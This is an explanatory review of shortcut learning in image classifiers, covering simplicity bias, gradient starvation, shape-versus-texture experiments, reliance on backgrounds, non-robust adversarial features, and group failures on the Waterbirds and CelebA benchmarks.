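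A large network can rely on only the simplest feature that predicts the label, even when it has the capacity to use others. Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on datasets with 50 inputs, one simple and the others banded, each of which determined the label perfectly on its own. They then shuffled the values of some inputs among the test examples, which breaks the link between those inputs and the label. Shuffling the simple input reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded inputs at once changed none of their predictions. The networks did have the capacity to learn the banded inputs, since those trained without the simple input learned them and reached 100% accuracy.

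Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified by the digit alone, although GoogLeNet could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles when they were the only cue. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. After a few steps of training, its weights on the simple input are larger than those on a three-band input by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs.

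In one experiment, the simple input predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each of the other inputs, now with seven bands, did so 100% of the time. The networks still relied on the simple input and scored about 95% on new data, whatever learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay the researchers used. The two-feature linear model would eventually have switched to the perfect feature, but these networks did not. Networks can therefore favor a simpler feature over a more accurate one even when this lowers their accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data.

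In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) found a less extreme pattern when the simple feature does not determine the label by itself. In one of his datasets, each digit appeared with two kinds of photograph, and the photograph determined the label. The digit 1, for example, came with either a car or a cat. When he later combined digits and photographs freely, the network labelled 99.7% of images containing a 1 as either "car" or "cat". When a 1 appeared with a dog, it nearly always chose "cat". The network used the digit to narrow the options and the photograph to choose between them, so it had learned something about animals and vehicles. Du then retrained only the last layer on freely combined images, which raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, still below the 88% of a network trained on the photographs alone. Some of the detail that distinguishes a dog from a cat had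 probably never reached that layer.

It is unclear how far simplicity bias explains failures on real photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are usually the simple ones, but nobody can count the linear pieces needed to recognise an object in a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define the bias without listing features in advance. As Bombari and Mondelli describe it, the definition is based on how few directions in the input one can keep without substantially changing the trained network. The bias can therefore be measured in more settings, though only for networks with one hidden layer.

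Simplicity bias can also cause harm when there is no shortcut to learn. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that models can perform worse on one group merely because its examples are more complex for the model, even when the groups are the same size.

### Availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Earlier work had often mixed the two. A feature becomes more available if its scale increases, and less available if it lies behind a series of nonlinear transformations. They predict that a model can rely on an available feature over a more predictive one.

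They tested this on generated data in which they could set both properties. Some reliance on a correlated feature may be optimal, as in the noisy two-feature model, so they measured how closely a network's decisions followed each feature and compared the result with the best possible classifier for the same data. In one test, the core feature was right 90% of the time, and the spurious feature was right 85% of the time but had 64 times the scale. Networks relied on the spurious feature more than the best classifier did, and this excess was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of this bias.

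That last finding is consistent with the calculation above, where scale had a large effect on a linear model. Scale affects a linear model's predictions during training, or when a penalty keeps the weights small. It doesn't affect the finished model in unpenalised least squares, because doubling a feature's scale halves its final weight and leaves the predictions the same.

For networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derive a rule from the NTK approximation. Let $a_i$ be the scale of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. If the hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, then the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

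$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.04$. By this rule, the less accurate feature dominates once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the other. But the derivation relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias. The difference between the two sensitivities first appears in a ninth derivative, which is little help in predicting the size of the effect in practice.

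Their image experiments are stronger evidence. They showed ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on the circle, even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. In photographs from Waterbirds, the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than it should have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on these birds. None of these changes affects the correlation between background and label, so the improvements are good evidence that a background's size and colour affect how much a network uses it.

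The two properties are harder to separate once training starts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability on trained models and finds that a feature's availability rises with its correlation with the label. The paper also reports that its measure can miss a shortcut if the model learns another one first. This happened on Waterbirds, where the landbird majority acted as a second shortcut.

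### Gradient starvation

None of this explains why a network fails to add the core feature later, once it has learned the spurious one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give an answer based on the loss that most classifiers use, *cross-entropy*. For two classes it is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = y f(x)$ is the *margin*, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The influence of an example on the next training step is proportional to

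$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At the start of training, $m = 0$ and each example has an influence of 0.5. Once a feature has pushed an example's margin to 4.6, the example's influence is only 0.01. The photograph may still show a duck clearly, but the network now learns little about ducks from it. Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two linked features of unequal strength, again in the NTK approximation.

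The researchers' simplest test uses points in a plane that form two interlocking curves. In one version, a straight line can just separate the classes. A network with 500 hidden units used only the horizontal position and drew a boundary very close to the points. When the researchers moved the points slightly so that no straight line could separate them, the same network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. Dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not produce the curved boundary in the separable version. The experiment fits the mechanism well, because the small shift determined whether the easy feature could reduce the loss to almost nothing.

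If confident answers cause the starvation, penalising confidence should relieve it. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore replaced the usual penalty on weights with a penalty on the squared output, which they call *spectral decoupling*. They tested a variant of this penalty on telling blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 40%. The variant raised this to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 95% to 92%. Part of the gain may come from tuning the variant's four settings.

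Another of their tests, Colored MNIST, is less informative about starvation. When the relation between digit colour and label was reversed, ordinary training scored 23.7% and training with the penalty scored 68.4%. But colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, while random label errors meant that the digit's shape could predict the label correctly in only 75%. The best predictor for the training data would therefore rely on colour too, for the same reason that least squares gave the background a weight of 0.76.

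A feature that gains an early lead may also strengthen itself. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that each layer of a network comes to amplify the inputs to which the network's output is most sensitive. For the weight matrix $W_i$ of layer $i$, with $h_i(x_k)$ the input to that layer for example $k$ and $\nabla f_i$ the gradient of the output with respect to that input, they claim that

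$$W_i^{\top}W_i \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f_i\big(h_i(x_k)\big)\,\nabla f_i\big(h_i(x_k)\big)^{\top}.$$

The diagonal of the left side then shows which inputs a layer has amplified. The relation has been proved only for restricted kinds of training, but the two sides were closely correlated in networks trained on more than a hundred tasks. The diagonal also revealed a shortcut in a network that detected lipstick in portraits, which relied mostly on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced the network's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.2.

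Longer training can also increase a network's reliance on a shortcut. In one experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes from trucks using only 553 images, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The network soon fitted almost all the training images, but classified only about 80% of new ones correctly. As training continued, the first layer amplified the star and test accuracy rose to 99.4%. This increase could be mistaken for an improvement in recognising the vehicles themselves.

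### Memorising the exceptions

Gradient starvation leaves the mismatched examples with most of the influence. Suppose the two-feature model has margins of 4.6 on the 950 matching photographs and −2.6 on the 50 mismatched ones. Under cross-entropy, the 950 have a combined influence of about 9.5 and the 50 have about 46.5. Even so, a large enough network can fit these 50 photographs by memorising them, without learning to recognise the birds. Something like this probably happened in the experiment with the 95% feature, where networks reached up to 99.9% accuracy on the training data without learning any of the perfect features.

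Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied the effect of making models much larger than they need to be to fit every training example. In simulations and on two image datasets, larger models had lower average error but could have higher error on minority groups. The researchers attribute this to training favouring solutions that memorise fewer examples, an explanation they analyse in a linear setting.

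A model can fit all 1,000 bird photographs by using the background and memorising the 50 exceptions, or by using the bird, with the 92% accuracy assumed earlier, and memorising 80. Using the background requires less memorising. Both models have zero training error, but memorising a photograph doesn't help with new ones, so the model that uses the background will do badly on new waterbirds on land.

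On this account, the share of examples in the majority groups should matter, and so should the clarity of the spurious signal relative to its noise, since a model relying on a faint or erratic background would have to memorise more of the majority as well. Sagawa and colleagues found that both mattered. The account also led them to try discarding majority examples until the groups were equal. With 25 photographs from each group, a model relying on the background would have to memorise 50 of the 100, while one relying on the bird would have to memorise only 8. Discarding data gave low minority error in large models, while the standard approach of giving minority examples extra weight failed. It probably failed because a model that has memorised an example already has almost no loss on it, so multiplying that loss by ten changes little.

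*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) proves a related result for training data that the core features alone could classify perfectly. It concerns the *maximum-margin* classifier, which separates the classes with the smallest possible weights. Fitting a few examples usually takes smaller weights than fitting many, so a classifier can use the spurious feature to fit the majority and small weights on the core features to fit the minority. The theorem compares the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone with the size needed for the whole dataset. The maximum-margin classifier must put substantial weight on the spurious feature if the minority needs much smaller core weights than the whole dataset, and only a small weight if the two sizes are nearly equal.

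### Penalties on the weights

Developers often add a penalty for large weights, known as *ridge regularisation* or weight decay, because it tends to improve accuracy on new data. The first two-feature model has a perfect core feature of scale 1 and a spurious feature of scale 2. For this model, one can calculate exactly which weights minimise the average squared error plus $\lambda(w_c^2 + w_s^2)$. The table gives the size of each feature's contribution to the output.

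| Penalty $\lambda$ | Core feature | Spurious feature | Net output on mismatched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 (right) |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.39 (right) |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.53 | −0.27 (wrong) |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | −0.17 (wrong) |

The penalty on large weights favours the spurious feature because a feature with a large scale needs only a small weight to affect the output. This can happen even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the training data are unlimited.

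Bombari and Mondelli prove a general form of this pattern for linear regression with many inputs. Their measure of reliance starts near zero, rises with the penalty, and eventually falls back as the entire output shrinks. A shrinking output can still have the wrong sign, as the last row shows. They also prove, under some conditions on the data, that the penalty with the lowest loss on new data from the same source lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising. A developer who chooses the penalty in the usual way, by performance on held-out data, will therefore choose a model that relies to some extent on the spurious feature. For a given penalty, a simpler spurious feature both increased reliance and lowered the ordinary test loss.

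Large models can behave as if they had such a penalty even when nobody adds one. Bombari and Mondelli show this for *random features* models, in which the first layer has random weights that never change and training adjusts only the second. With many more parameters than examples, the model makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\right).$$

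Here $2d$ is the number of inputs, $n$ the number of examples and $N$ the number of parameters. $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ describe the linear and nonlinear parts of the function that each hidden unit applies. The first term remains when $\lambda = 0$, so a nonlinear model still has a positive penalty. In a test with two hidden-unit functions, a clearly nonlinear one gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and noticeable reliance on the spurious feature, while a nearly linear one gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

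The theory offers a reason other than memorisation for why large models rely on spurious features. It does not cover networks that also train their first layer, although an ordinary two-layer network behaved similarly on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. Bombari and Mondelli note that the earlier evidence on model size came from training that gave extra weight to minority groups, and that the effect of size under ordinary training was less well understood.

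### The optimiser

A study of a newer optimiser, *Muon*, shows that the simplicity bias of gradient descent can help, though this report has mostly treated it as a fault. Muon is a method for updating a network's weights that has become popular because it trains quickly, and the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 used it. Ordinary gradient descent moves a weight matrix furthest in the directions where the gradient is largest. Muon aims to make the update equally large in every direction the gradient contains, by replacing the gradient's singular value decomposition $USV^{\top}$ with $UV^{\top}$.

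Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, use linear networks to explain the consequence. In these networks, gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed. Earlier researchers had argued that this should make Muon safer when the data contain a shortcut, since a strong spurious feature could no longer crowd out a weaker core feature.

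To test the claim, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed which digit it was. They trained networks with Muon and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, and then tested them on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it learned the digit, the stronger feature, first, while Muon learned the digit and the pixel together. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. This roughly matches what the first step of the two-feature model suggests, since the feature with the larger scale gets a head start.

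Learning everything at once had another drawback in a task with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. Every pairing of input and output kinds followed the same underlying rule, but training covered only some of the pairings. A network trained with SGD learned the rule and handled the missing pairings correctly. One trained with the simplified Muon fitted the training pairings equally well but failed on the missing ones.

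These are small, artificial tasks, and the pixel experiment compares the optimisers by their peak accuracy on digits without the pixel. SGD relied on the pixel more as training continued, so part of its advantage depends on stopping at the right time. A developer who had only images with the pixel could not tell when to stop.

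## Where learned features and human judgement disagree

A good image classifier and a person usually give the same answer on ordinary photographs, but this agreement is little evidence of how either reached it. A cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, and either might be enough to identify it. To find out whether a model uses the same features as people, researchers have to alter the photographs so that two features suggest different answers or one feature is missing.

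### Shape against texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a method known as *cue conflict*. The researchers made images such as a cat covered in elephant skin using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They showed 1,280 of these images, from 16 categories, to ten people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

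The *shape bias* is the share of answers that matched the shape, among all those that matched either the shape or the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

The shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet50. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and click on the textures.

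Geirhos and colleagues blamed the training data for the networks' behaviour. Earlier work had built networks that could examine only 9-by-9-pixel squares of an image and could not relate one square to another. Such a network's top five guesses still included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet images, so a network can do well on ImageNet without learning overall shapes. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. On the repainted images, that figure was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%.

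This network's shape bias came with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, 60.2% instead of 76.1%. Training on both sets of images and then again on the ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%. The repainted images also seemed to make networks more robust, though the results were mixed. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, where lower scores are better, ordinary training scored 76.7, training on repainted images alone 77.3, and training on both 69.3. A stronger shape bias was therefore not enough by itself to improve the overall score.

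### Taking one cue away

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to both sides of this comparison. The "textures" also carried colour and pieces of shape. For example, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many bottles or clocks side by side as textures for man-made objects, and each bottle or clock kept its shape. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so it filled the whole frame while the shape occupied only part of it. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

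Their more basic objection is that a conflict between cues measures preference, which can differ from reliance. A network might follow texture whenever texture and shape disagree, yet classify ordinary photographs well without texture. Burgert and colleagues therefore used *cue suppression*. They weakened one cue, left the others as intact as possible, and measured the remaining accuracy. They smoothed away fine surface detail to suppress texture and converted images to greyscale to suppress colour. To suppress shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts.

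Twenty people took part, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered images. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP is the model that matches images with text.

| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
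| ResNet50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ordinary ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training can greatly reduce the dependence. Both ResNet50 rows describe the same architecture, so training matters a good deal. But EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape, even with a modern training recipe.

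The comparison between texture and shape is less secure than the comparison between people and networks. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape, so a larger drop in a network's accuracy from shuffling may partly reflect the stronger treatment. People and networks saw the same altered images, however, so the difference between 76% and 28% doesn't depend on the two treatments being equally strong. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the improvement from modern training may come from exposure to similar images, because some modern recipes alter training images in ways that resemble shuffled squares.

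### A second look at cue conflict

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked whether people can recognise the cues in the 2018 images. They asked 88 participants to identify shapes and textures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. If people can't agree on which texture an image shows, their failure to choose it is weak evidence that they prefer shape.

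Shape bias also doesn't measure how often a model recognises either the shape or the texture. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gets 80% and 20% right. Real models can score low on both. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all their labels, the top answer matched the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

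Kim and colleagues made a new set of 6,000 images from 20 classes, ten that are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. They scored each cue by the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the correct label in the model's ranking of all labels, so a correct label in second place scores 1/2. The *texture preference* is the texture score divided by the sum of both scores. For ResNet50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images. Among ResNet50 networks trained in 32 different ways, those with higher scores on both cues tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

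The figure of 0.49 could change with a different choice of classes, because the two cues come from different classes. It compares how well a network recognises, say, an hourglass by shape with how well it recognises a strawberry by texture. It also measures which cues a network can use when they are available, and a network that can use both might still favour one when they conflict.

The 2018 finding that people and networks answered very differently on the cue-conflict images still holds, but the images were too unclear for "78% texture" to measure ResNet50's preference in general. Burgert and colleagues also argue against an *inherent* texture bias, but Geirhos and colleagues did not claim one. They attributed the bias to ImageNet and showed that other training data could reverse it. The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. In both sets of experiments, an ordinary ResNet50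 relied much more than people did on small-scale detail, whether that detail is called texture or local shape, and different training reduced the difference.

### Backgrounds in ImageNet models

Background is easier to interpret than texture, because cutting out an object separates it from its surroundings more cleanly than any filter separates texture from shape. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of the images correctly, compared with 11% by chance.

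Like any partial-input test, this one doesn't show whether a network uses the background when the object is visible. Xiao and colleagues therefore pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy measures how much a matching background matters. The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. The researchers could not explain why it was larger for the second group. More accurate networks tended to get more information from backgrounds alone, but they were also misled less when the background changed.

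For 87.5% of the objects, they also found a background that made the network name the background's class instead. This is a worst case, since they could search through many backgrounds for each object. They estimate that about 35% of images *require* their background, meaning that the network was right about the original picture but wrong once the object had a random background. Some of those errors probably come from the pasting itself, because the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 fell from 96.2% to 82.3% even when the new background came from the same class.

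Newer models still rely on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds that were progressively less related to them and tested 35 models, including CLIP. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least related backgrounds, and it fell for every model. CLIP had nearly matched people in the suppression test, so a model can resemble people on one measure and still have a clear dependence on context. (Relatedness here comes from the way trained classifiers arrange their classes. When Bersch and colleagues used a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts instead, they did not find the same steady decline.)

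Some of these errors occurred even though the core feature, the object itself, was available inside the model. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and combines information from them. In some of the images it misclassified, many individual patches still pointed to the right object. A simple procedure that used the patches to re-rank the model's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it.

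### Features that people cannot see

People can look at a background and say whether it should count. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) describe features that nobody can judge in this way. They study *adversarial examples*, images altered so slightly that people notice nothing, although a classifier changes its answer. They argue that many of these images, which researchers had tended to treat as glitches, work by altering patterns that really do predict the label.

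In their definitions, a feature $f$ turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The feature is *useful* if it is correlated with the label, and *robustly useful* if it stays correlated after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

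A useful, *non-robust* feature meets only the condition on the left. Suppose a faint pattern has strength $+1$ in every photograph of a waterbird and $-1$ in every photograph of a landbird, while a bold marking on the bird has strength $+50$ or $-50$. Both predict the label perfectly. If an attacker can shift each by 2 units, the faint pattern's correlation with the label falls from 1 to $-1$, while the marking's correlation, after dividing by 50, falls only from 1 to 0.96. Ordinary training does not specifically favour the marking, because both features reduce the loss.

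To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They began with an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, say of a dog, they chose a class at random, say "cat", and changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier classified it as a cat. They then labelled the picture "cat", though any person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

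The new network classified 63.3% of the real photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained in the ordinary way and 10% for random guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the new network scored 87.9% and the ordinary one 96.6%. The visible contents of the training pictures had almost no connection with their labels, so the new network must have learned mostly from the tiny changes.

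In a harder version, every class was given a fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for all dogs. The visible features consistently predicted the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would label real dogs as cats. Accuracy on real photographs was still 43.7% for CIFAR-10 and 64.4% for the reduced ImageNet.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects several replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the tiny changes had added faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat. He found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. That weakens the experiment with random labels, but it does not explain the harder version well, because there the strongest visible features point to the wrong class. In another reply, *Two Examples of Useful,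 Non-Robust Features*, Goh examined what counts as a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition would include a mixture of a useful visible feature and a useless fragile one, but they answer that networks trained on such mixtures would not have recognised real photographs.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fool one classifier without using any predictive feature of the data. A network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. This is compatible with the original result of Ilyas and colleagues, who had said that adversarial examples might also have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories and uses the name "adversarial bugs" only for blind spots of one particular trained network.

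*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should be called "useful". It argues that a truly useful feature should help under several ways of training a model, not just ordinary training with labels. Even if non-robust features fail this broader test, the relabelling experiment still shows that ordinary classifiers can learn them and that these features predict labels on new photographs from the same source.

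### When human judgement is the right standard

None of these experiments settles whether the model or the person should change. That depends on why the person rejects the feature.

People often reject a feature because they expect it to stop working. This is a forecast, and a rough calculation can test it. In the bird example, the background classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 50% where backgrounds no longer match birds, while the classifier that uses the bird stays at 92%. If a fraction $q$ of future photographs comes from places without the match, the background classifier's accuracy is $0.95 - 0.45q$, which is below 0.92 once $q$ exceeds about 7%. A developer who plans to use the software in new places should therefore make the model give way. If the photographs will always come from the same collection, the forecast is wrong, and the person has no objection left on grounds of average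 accuracy. (The rare mismatched birds may still matter for other reasons.)

Anyone who predicts that a learned feature will fail has to specify how they expect the data to change. As Bell and Wang point out, researchers who call a correlation spurious because it won't generalise rarely say which new data they have in mind, and no correlation holds in all possible data. Non-robust features, for example, keep working until someone tampers with the image, so the case against them is strong for a system that attackers might target but weaker for one that sorts a private archive.

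Other objections are moral, and they hold even if the model stays accurate. Bell and Wang describe a recruitment tool at Amazon that marked down women's applications after training on résumés that came mostly from men. The objection is that applicants' sex should not affect their chances, and it would have been just as strong if the pattern had kept predicting the company's hiring decisions perfectly. Here the model should be changed to match human judgement, even if that lowers its measured accuracy.

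Moral objections still depend partly on facts, which people can get wrong. A classifier that uses gender to guess hair colour relies on a sensitive attribute, but Bell and Wang think it is unlikely to do much harm by reinforcing stereotypes. A stronger objection is that it makes more mistakes about blond men. Moral objections also depend on what the model is used for. An image generator that shows nurses as women and chief executives as men reflects who mostly holds those jobs today. That might suit a picture of the present workforce but be a bad choice for a children's book about careers.

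Finally, people can reject a feature by mistake. Texture is useful for classifying satellite and aerial images, even though the 2018 experiment might suggest that a good classifier should go by shape. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed texture in these images, networks lost much of their accuracy, probably because fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns. On most of the medical datasets they tried, networks depended heavily on colour, which specialists also use when they examine skin or stained tissue. Training these models to ignore texture or colour would remove a core feature, so in these cases the human judgement should change.

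The 2018 experiment also recorded how people see rather than what they think should count. Its main human result came from ten people aged 20 to 29, and Bell and Wang cite evidence that some findings about visual perception differ between societies.

When people object to a feature that a model has learned, it can be hard to tell at first whether they are mistaken or have correctly predicted that the model will fail. The pneumonia classifier used something that doctors did not, and until it did badly on scans from new hospitals, its developers could have taken this for a sign of disease that doctors had missed. Before people rely on a feature they don't understand, they need to test the model on data where the suspected accidental connection no longer holds. If the model stays accurate in several such tests, the feature may be something that people had overlooked.

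## How reliance on misleading features fails when the data change

When the core feature in the two-feature model is noisy, training gives the bird a weight of about 0.16 and the background about 0.76. The model's accuracy on new photographs then depends almost entirely on how often the background matches the bird.

If the background matches, the model almost never makes a mistake. If it doesn't, the model is correct only when the evidence from the bird outweighs the background, which requires $y\,x_c$ to exceed $0.76/0.16$, or about 4.7. With Gaussian noise, $y\,x_c$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so this happens in roughly one mismatched photograph in 10,000. The model's accuracy is therefore almost equal to $q$, the share of photographs in which the background matches, as it is for the background classifier. A model that uses only the bird gets 84% whatever the value of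 $q$, so the biased model is more accurate until $q$ falls below 84%.

Part of this fragility comes from the squared-error loss. With unlimited data, cross-entropy leads to the most accurate classifier possible for the training distribution, which predicts "waterbird" when

$$x_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) a > 0.$$

At $p = 0.95$, the background's weight is 1.47 times the bird's instead of 4.7 times. This classifier correctly classifies 99.3% of matching photographs and 31.9% of mismatched ones.

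| Share of photographs where the background matches | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 96% | 84% |
| 84% | 84% | 89% | 84% |
| 50% (no link) | 50% | 66% | 84% |
| 5% (link reversed) | 5% | 35% | 84% |

Someone who compared these models on held-out photographs from the same source would choose a biased one, and a larger held-out set would only make them more confident. The test accurately measures performance on photographs from that source, where the background does help.

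Simulations with trained models give a similar result. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one in which shape determines the label and colour matches the label with probability $p$, but the colour link is reversed in the test data. As $p$ rose to 0.98, the accuracy of a model trained in the ordinary way rose towards 99% on the training distribution and fell to 14% on the test data, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. A rule based on colour alone would have scored 2% on the test data, so the model must still have used shape to some extent.

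The same trade-off appears in object detection, where a model must both find and name the objects in a picture. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports an experiment with buses and trucks. When the researchers strengthened the link between colour and category from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.

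### Waterbirds and CelebA

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset to measure this failure in a standard image network. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a picture of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of each kind of bird appeared on land and half on water, which gave enough examples of the rare combinations to measure the network's performance on them.

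Another experiment used the hair-colour task from CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature. The table shows how well ResNet50 classified new images after three versions of ordinary training.

| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, trained until it fitted the data | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty on the weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds, training stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
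| CelebA, trained until it fitted the data | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty on the weights | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| CelebA, training stopped early | 94.6% | 25.0% |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy differs by 3.5 percentage points across the three versions, and worst-group accuracy differs by more than 53. On CelebA, the penalty raised average accuracy by one point and lowered worst-group accuracy by about three, so a developer who tuned the penalty for average accuracy would have slightly reduced accuracy on the worst group. The networks that fitted the data correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. Their errors on new images are what one would expect if they had memorised the exceptions.

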